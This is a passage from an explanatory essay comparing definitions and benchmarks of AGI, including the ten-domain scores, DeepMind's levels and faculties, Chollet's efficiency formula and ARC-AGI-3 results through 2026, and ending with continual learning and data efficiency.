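A stronger defence is that human abilities depend on one another. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and poor working memory can hold back reasoning. But machine abilities may not depend on one another in the same way. A person who couldn't store new memories would never learn calculus, whereas GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, because training had already put the mathematics into its weights. Its inability to store memories affects what it can learn from users after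 training, but not most of what it already knows.

Equal weights raise a similar difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to prioritize breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points, and the model averages only 40% over the other seven domains. Doubling the weight of memory storage would lower its total to 52%.

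A system at 100% has full marks in every domain, so the choice of weights or average doesn't change what it takes to reach 100%. The dispute is about how to describe systems below 100%, and the ten separate scores are more informative about those than any average.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, avoid a single finish line. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, classifies systems by performance and by generality. Performance has five levels above "no AI", which compare a system with people:

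| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
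| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A later version of the paper renames the fourth level "Exceptional". To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks aren't required. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that language models were competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but only emerging on most tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI". Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update still put current systems at that level.

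The word "most" makes this framework more tolerant of gaps than the ten-domain definition. Morris and colleagues don't give an exact figure, but they expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people aren't good at everything either. They also write that finding tasks people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system isn't an AGI at some level. Taken literally, this means a few failures could disqualify a system that passes nearly everything else. The two rules are compatible only if failures must be common or important enough to count, and the paper gives no test for that.

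Comparing systems with skilled adults also makes the standard much harder to meet. A system's English writing, for example, is ranked only against people who are fluent and literate in English. Todd finds this sensible because employers hire specialists, not people chosen at random. But no single person writes code as well as a median programmer, drafts contracts as well as a median lawyer and translates most of the world's languages as well as a median translator. A "Competent AGI" would therefore have a wider range of skills than any human. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject such a combined standard and require only what one well-educated person can do.

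The framework also has no agreed set of tasks, so different people can place the same system at different levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, praises the framework for treating generality as a separate dimension but criticises it for lacking a fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing tests. It notes that these decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. This is a concern when the laboratory also builds the systems being classified.

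### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed a more exact way to compare AI systems with people. They think earlier efforts, including the ten-domain definition, don't cover all of human cognition and lack good data on how people perform. Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting distracting impulses). Two others, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the eight.

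These faculties differ greatly from the ten domains. Mathematics is not a separate faculty, so GPT-5's perfect score in it would count only as part of broader abilities such as problem solving. Learning, attention and metacognition are each separate faculties. Speed, which made up a tenth of the earlier total, is recorded separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Both groups drew on research into human minds but chose different abilities, so the choice involves judgment as well as evidence.

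To evaluate a system, researchers first give it a range of tasks for each faculty, some easy for people and some hard, in varied formats. The questions should be kept private so that no model can have trained on them, and independent auditors should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent the adult population in age and other characteristics, and everyone in it should have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. For each faculty, researchers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. If it beats 730 out of 1,000 people at reasoning, it is at the 73rd percentile.

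Percentiles let researchers compare abilities measured by very different tests, but they can exaggerate small weaknesses on easy tasks. Suppose 95% of people count the objects in a set of pictures without a mistake. A system that gets 98% of the pictures right would then be in the bottom 5%. Percentiles also hide differences at the top, because a system slightly better than everyone in the sample gets the same percentile as one that is vastly better. Reporting raw scores as well would help with both problems. Burnell and colleagues also ask for estimates of uncertainty, partly because a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

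The paper's profiles are hypothetical, not measurements of real systems, and Burnell and colleagues say existing tests aren't good enough to produce reliable ones. With the framework, they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Entrants were to create tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where Burnell and colleagues thought the gaps in testing were largest. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. Even good entries in all five categories would cover only half of the faculties, and a full profile would still need scores from the human sample.

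### Whether human tests work for machines

A memory test for people usually consists of a small task, such as repeating a list of digits. Psychologists care about the result because it predicts how well a person will do on other tasks that use memory. Those predictions come from studies of people, so they may fail for a system that does the task differently. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers, and that researchers should check this before using them.

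The ten-domain scheme, for example, gives GPT-5 only 3 points out of 10 for speed, partly because the model was slow at handling images and sound. A person's slow reactions to a picture might reflect how the brain processes information, but GPT-5's could reflect how OpenAI connected the parts of its product or how busy its servers were. Reading raises a different problem, since people have to recognise words by sight while a language model receives text directly. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. This standard compares the results without assuming that the process is the same.

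Defenders of these frameworks reply that Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities directly, which gives a system fewer chances to use one skill to cover for another. Burnell and colleagues use several kinds of task for each faculty and keep the questions secret, so a system is less likely to score well because it memorised the answers or because one format happens to suit it. Both frameworks also focus on what a system achieves rather than how it does so.

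These replies work well for finding out whether a system can do the tasks on the list, but less well for predicting how it will perform on everything else. A system that can't remember an address from yesterday has failed at something useful, whatever the reason. A person who passes tests of planning can probably organise a house move, but we have to test machines to find out whether the same holds for them. Failing a well-chosen task is therefore stronger evidence against generality than passing it is for generality.

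The choice of tools can also change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, but recognise that built-in tools can defeat the purpose of a test. If a system searches the internet for historical events, for example, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory of history. They want researchers to decide which tools to allow in each test, and to give human participants the same ones. Morris and colleagues had earlier left the question open, but suggested that the comparison should match real use. A self-driving car, for example, should perhaps be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because it would replace such a driver.

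The two approaches could lead to different judgments of GPT-5's zero for memory storage. With a harness that saved notes, the same model could probably remember a grocery list or an address, and a test of the whole system would give it credit. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a workaround, though their definition concerns abilities and doesn't specify where in the system a memory must be kept. The disagreement would be easier to settle with harder tests, such as whether the system can apply a correction weeks later to a situation its notes don't mention.

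## General as learning new skills quickly

A system could get a perfect score on tests of every human ability, and the scores would still not show how much training it had needed. François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills, argues that the amount of training needed matters more than the scores.

Chollet's reason is that developers can make a system as skilled as they want at any task they know in advance, by writing rules for it or adding training data. The system's score then reflects their knowledge and budget more than its ability to learn. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of it. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, some players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

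Making the list of abilities longer doesn't solve this problem, because developers can train for each new item. The only way to prepare for a task that nobody foresaw is to build something that learns quickly. Such tasks are common in ordinary work. A new employee may have to use software that exists in only one company, and doctors in early 2020 had to treat a disease that was in no textbook. When somebody has already paid to cover a task, such as translating contracts, the customer doesn't care how the translator learned. Drexler's collection of services would handle those tasks, but there would be a delay whenever a request was for something no existing service covered.

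### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence over all possible tasks, so that nobody would have to choose a list. They treat a task as an environment, meaning anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. A maze with a reward at the exit is one example, and chess against a particular opponent is another. The universal intelligence of an agent is

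Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one millionth. The formula needs some weighting like this because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same.

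Learning doesn't appear in the formula, but an agent can't score well without it. The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to find out by acting. A program that can only play chess would score close to zero.

Nobody can compute Υ. The sum has infinitely many terms, and K is an even bigger obstacle. Proving that a 500-bit program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without finishing, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The weights also depend on the programming language, which the definition doesn't specify. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation that tests an agent on a random sample of environments, but it still requires choosing a language.

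Υ also gives full credit for built-in knowledge. Suppose engineers built the solutions to a thousand simple environments into one agent, while another agent had to work them out. The first agent would score higher on those environments without having learned anything.

### Skill relative to knowledge and practice

Chollet's definition corrects for built-in knowledge by dividing by it. In a simplified form, leaving out some weights, it is

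intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are whatever the system has before it starts that helps with the task. Experience is the relevant information it takes in while practising. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the practice does not provide. It is low if the test repeats the practice problems and high if the test has situations the practice never covered.

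Suppose Ana and Ben both learn an unfamiliar card game and end up winning equally often against the same opponents, but Ana needed 20 practice games and Ben needed 400. In made-up units, skill is 1, difficulty is 0.6 and priors are 0.1 for both, while experience is 0.1 for Ana and 0.9 for Ben. Ana's result is (1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 3, and Ben's is (1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. A test of skill alone would rate them as equals. If Ana turned out to have played a very similar game for years, her priors might rise to 0.9, and her result would fall to 0.6, the same as Ben's.

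The full version of this formula can't be computed either, because Chollet also defines its terms by the lengths of shortest programs. It is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Test designers can try to keep priors and experience roughly equal by requiring only knowledge that everyone has, giving everyone the same few examples, and using tasks that nobody has seen. Chollet built the first ARC-AGI test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, on these principles.

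### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, such as completing every unfinished square. The puzzles require no language or schooling because they rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist.

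For years the test worked as Chollet intended. Language models improved at almost everything else, but their scores on it rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles.

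ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that took people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The best score among the 1,455 teams in that year's public contest was 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

Some of this progress may come from extensive training on similar puzzles, a source of skill that Chollet wanted to exclude. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop to run the tests, describes how this can happen. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, train it on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat this millions of times. The model then needs to adapt much less on the real test. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers with no mention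 of ARC-AGI, yet treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, matching the test's colour code. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much they raised the model's score.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The controls are up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal.

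Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they wait for the player to move, so quick reactions don't help. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also required that a player acting at random beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the tutorials.

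Only 25 games are public. The foundation keeps 55 private for testing companies' models and another 55 for its annual contest. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less than it would have with the earlier tests.

The score depends on how many actions a machine needs compared with people. For each level,

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

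If the human figure is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is that ratio squared, or 1%. A machine that takes 12 actions scores 69%. Because of the squaring, a system that completed every level with twice as many actions as people would score 25% instead of 50%, even though it had worked out every game. In the foundation's own test runs, the machine has to stop after five times the human number of actions, so the one that needed 100 would be cut off at 50 and score zero.

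Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the game's score and the tutorial one-fifteenth. A machine that fails the last level can score at most 67% on the game, however efficient it was on the others. The total score is the average over all games.

### The people in the human baseline

The human figures come from 486 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid at least $115, plus $5 for every game completed. Each person tried about nine games, once each. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them had finished it.

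ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each public game, which add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of fourteen completed another. From the same recordings, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

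The foundation changed the human baseline after previewing the games. It had originally compared machines with the second-best player on each level, but in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions, so the comparison partly measured luck. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that slightly outperforming people on some levels can make up for one poor level. A game's total still can't exceed 100%.

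According to ARC Prize, these changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI. They could raise the score of a machine close to human efficiency by much more. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, a machine that took 30 would score 44% against the old baseline and 100% against the new one. The median still excludes everyone who gave up, so it is a more demanding baseline than one that includes all the people tested.

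### Scores from March to December 2026

No frontier model scored above 0.5% when the games were released. By November, models from three companies scored above 97%, but only in a harness that preserved their reasoning between moves.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
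| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are for the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test companies' models. Most of the scores are in ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of the foundation's test scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the standard scores of the last three models. Many smaller or cheaper models still score near the bottom. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so doing well on the earlier puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on the games.

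In the spring, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. The models often worked out what an action did but not how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out that one key rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but never concluded that it should turn the bucket before pouring. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball at bricks. The models could also beat a level while misunderstanding its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

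Claude Opus 5 did much better in July. It described some of the games in algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra went further in September, keeping notes in a shorthand it had made up to record where each object was, which control moved it and which steps remained. When its harness also let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added others for combat and predicting patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

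ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

Before the launch, the foundation's researchers had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from AI, since even a machine that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. They now write that this is still true of programs that search by brute force, but not of the best models, which tend either to miss the rules of a game or to grasp them and then play about as efficiently as people. The failed prediction is important because it concerned learning rather than skill. Needing much more experience than people was supposed to be the lasting weakness of these systems, and on this test it disappeared within six months.

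### How much the harness contributes

At high effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that preserves its reasoning. The weights and the games were the same, so the difference comes from whether the model kept its reasoning between moves.

With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its reply. In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to a sixth. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that official scores use the same settings for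 every company to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It argues that the standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. The standard harness is reasonable for comparing models with one another, but the harness that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing them with people, who could remember their thoughts between moves. Astra's results suggest that memory was the main obstacle. It scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting when its reasoning was preserved, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness.

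The harness doesn't explain all of the progress, because the best score with the standard harness alone rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. Astra's 62.7% was also above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, even though that estimate is for the easier public games.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness especially for these games. They had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way, with no change to its weights. So part of what looked like a missing ability in mid-2026 was an ability that the model didn't use without help. But people supplied the strategy, and the system reran low-scoring games and kept the better result.

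The foundation's own tests show that such help can transfer poorly. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness from Duke University and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Preserving a model's reasoning doesn't give it a strategy for any game, so this objection doesn't apply to Astra's 99.9% score.

### Practice on similar games

The most serious doubt about the results is that they may reflect training before the test. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a machine takes in each game, which is a good measure of experience in Chollet's formula, but it doesn't measure priors. If a company trained its model on a hundred thousand invented grid games with hidden rules, the model would acquire a general skill at such games and need few actions in a new one. It would be like Ana in the card game example after years of playing something similar.

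The Decoder raised this possibility for Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, gave this some support. Opus 5 improved over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games.

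Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on one odd game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by less. The evidence, which concerns Opus 5 and not Astra, is therefore consistent with a real but narrower gain in learning, plus some benefit from familiarity.

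An experiment that controls the training would give a clearer answer. *Witness* (2026), a paper on games with hidden rules, separates two kinds of transfer that a single score combines. A model trained on some rules might improve only at new combinations of them, or it might also improve at games with rules it never practised. Only the second result would be strong evidence of the general learning Chollet has in mind.

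This question also bears on the foundation's explanation of why AI abilities are uneven. In April 2026, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that models reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and developers can check answers automatically, whereas human reasoning isn't limited in this way. The foundation objected to the phrase "jagged intelligence" because it thought models' strengths simply reflected their training. Success at games designed to need no specialist knowledge counts against this account, unless the companies had trained their models on many similar games. The companies haven't published enough about their training to settle whether they did.

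The human participants also started with prior knowledge. Most had probably played video games, and all had decades of experience with objects, space and other people's intentions. Language models have read far more than any person, but they receive each game as a table of numbers in text. No existing calculation puts these two kinds of preparation on one scale.

One alternative is to limit the total amount of training data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, without the answers to the test puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 public test puzzles and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that the old tests remain unsolved if we count data this way. This limit is closer to Chollet's formula because it counts all of the model's earlier training. It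 is also a much harsher standard than people face, since they bring prior knowledge to the puzzles.

### Counting actions, computing power and money

A count of actions leaves out the time and computation used between them. The foundation considered other resources, such as time, computing power and risk, and chose actions as a proxy for all of them. A model can therefore examine thousands of possible moves in its reasoning before it makes one, and only the move it makes is counted. The human participants could also think ahead, but they had about 20 minutes for each game.

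Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human participants cost about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. ARC Prize also puts the electricity a human brain would use in a 90-minute session at about 0.6 cents, though this is hard to compare with a company's prices, which cover chips, buildings and profit as well as power. Astra learned the games from less experience than people did, but it cost much more by either measure.

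The cost may be a temporary problem. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 contest. It used an open model, compressed to fit on one graphics card, and ran for nine hours without internet access. As it played, it saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files to consult later. It did not update its weights on the test games. But Frieder designed the system for this contest, and one of the submissions used weights trained on recordings of earlier play. The result shows how cheaply a system can play at this level once people have prepared it for the games, which is different from playing them unprepared.

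Chollet's formula divides by knowledge and experience, not by computing power, so cost matters less to his definition than to practical use. A system that learned any new job from a day of examples would count as a fast learner even if that day cost a million dollars, though few employers would use it at that price.

### Closed games and open tasks

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 would mean reaching human-level efficiency on a first attempt, averaged over all the private games. Astra met that standard on the 55 games used to test companies' models. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalization but does not call Astra an AGI. It notes that it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI.

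This position is compatible with what the foundation had written of its human test results, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt," although it could look like moving the goalposts. If any system that learns like a person should manage these games, then failing them rules a system out, but passing them removes only one reason for doubt. The weakness is that no result on any test in the series could show that a system had succeeded, and the foundation itself describes the gap it measures as a moving target.

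There is good reason for caution in this case. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and one careful experiment can establish a rule. Someone learning to sell insurance needs many customers to tell a good pitch from a poor one, because a good pitch often fails and a poor one sometimes works. Each game also has a definite end, and the player knows at once when a level is complete. A researcher or a manager has to decide what counts as success, and may wait months to find out whether a decision was right. Most of the games also take people only a few minutes, so they don't test whether a learner can build on what it learned last month.

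The critic Gary Marcus made a similar point on the day the foundation published its analysis. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the system impressive and welcomed its use of symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 results can't test that expectation, because every game has fixed rules that its designer already knew. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

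## General as learning on the job and keeping what is learned

A system can work out an unfamiliar game in minutes, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, and retain nothing about it the next day, because playing doesn't change its weights. A person who learned the game that way would usually still play it better a week later. Several prominent people in AI think retaining what is learned is the main ability current systems lack.

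The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued for this view in an essay published on 2 June 2025, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, including by tidying transcripts and picking out clips. He rated them five out of ten, but his main complaint was that they didn't get better. His human editors had noticed what the audience liked and used it to improve. When he wrote an essay with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, its suggestions improved after a while, but the improvement was gone by the next session. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending them away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

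Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further in a 26 September 2025 interview with Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. He argued that language models are the wrong starting point because they imitate what people write, whereas an intelligent system should act, see what happens and adjust. He also described a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. New employees become useful by learning about their own small part of it, such as what a particular client likes. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he objected even to the term "continual learning" because "all learning is continual".

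Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (25 November 2025) that a human being is not an AGI by the usual definition. Every person lacks a huge amount of knowledge, he said, and relies on continual learning instead. He described his goal as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can go out and become a programmer or a doctor. This is close to Turing's child machine, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require a finished set of abilities.

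A week later, on 2 December, Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* described a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that a job contains a hundred such small judgments, so building a training process for each one would cost more than it saved.

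### Four parts of "learns like humans"

Learning on the job and keeping what is learned involve at least four abilities that researchers can check separately. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. Retention means keeping old skills while learning new ones, and keeping the new ones too. Transfer means improving at tasks that differ from the ones practised. The fourth ability is choosing what to learn, which includes noticing a gap, finding experience that would fill it and judging whether it did.

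Someone with amnesia can learn a card game quickly and forget it overnight, so good sample efficiency doesn't guarantee retention. A database keeps everything stored in it but doesn't generalize from it. Patel's complaint in June 2025 was mostly about retention, while Sutskever considers poor generalization the more fundamental problem.

### The amount of language people and models need

Estimates of how much language children hear vary widely. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) gives 30 to 40 million words as a rough upper bound by age three. For age five, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists estimates from 6 million to 60 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers a contest to train models on about as many words as a child encounters, uses a range of 24 to 84 million by age 12.

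In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming they hear or read 2,000 words an hour. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times the human total. Patel puts current frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions and calls the gap "close to a million fold". That figure reflects the top of his range, and at 10 trillion tokens the gap would be 50,000-fold. Either gap is far larger than the disagreement about children.

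Some of it may depend on the skill measured. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained language models on transcripts of what individual children heard from 6 to 36 months of age. The models' grammar improved at an acceptable rate as the data grew, but their grasp of meaning and facts about the world improved more slowly than that of models trained on synthetic text. Word counts also understate how much practice small models get. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that a model that goes through 100 million words ten times has had a billion words of practice, while a child hears each sentence once.

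Children also get better at learning as they go. The 2026 study of word learning found that children's vocabulary growth speeds up with experience in a way that models' doesn't, even when the models train on speech addressed to children. The study suggests this only as a possible explanation for part of the gap.

One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so the genome can't contain a trained brain. He accepts that it could still specify a good way of learning. Sutskever thinks evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily but, much as Yudkowsky argued, not why they can learn mathematics and programming.

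Another objection is that children also see, touch and hear the world. Patel estimates that counting this input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf receive much less of it and are just as intelligent, so most of it can't be essential.

A third possibility is that models are simply too small, since larger networks learn more from each example. A standard formula lets one check this. In the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law, a model's avoidable error is

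A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. When developers divide their computing power between the two in the best way, the first term is about 0.82 times the second. Making the model infinitely large would remove the first term, and the same error would then need about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. If the formula holds that far beyond the models it was fitted to, size alone can't close a gap of 50,000.

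Comparisons of single skills are harder to interpret. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars need vastly more data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that the teenager has already had nearly two decades of practice at seeing and moving. Patel thinks the difference is still at least a thousandfold even counting those years. His better argument is that models need a lot of practice to learn a new skill even after general training. A programmer who knows three languages can pick up a fourth from a book, but AI developers still collect examples from many experts for each new skill, and may have a model attempt each practice problem hundreds of times.

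In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (2025), Jacques Pesnot Lerousseau and Christopher Summerfield used the same lessons to teach a rule to more than 500 people and to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They then tested whether each learner could apply the rule to new items or recall the items it had practised. Varied examples helped both people and transformers to generalize, repeated examples helped both to memorize, and a balanced mixture allowed them to do both. The order of the examples mattered only to people, who benefited from seeing the varied ones early. The experiment does less to explain why language models need so much more data in total than people do.

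### Forgetting, transfer and choosing what to learn

When a network is trained on something new, it often loses what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose its answer to task 1 is *a* + *b* and should be 2, while its answer to task 2 is *a* and should be 3. Both weights start at 1, which is correct for task 1. Training on task 2 raises *a* to 3 but leaves *b* unchanged, because *b* has no effect on that answer. Its answer to task 1 is now 4. Setting *a* to 3 and *b* to −1 would have solved both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would have found that solution.

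Large networks have many more weights, but each weight still contributes to many skills. Developers therefore mix old material with the new, which works but requires keeping the old material and training on it again. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

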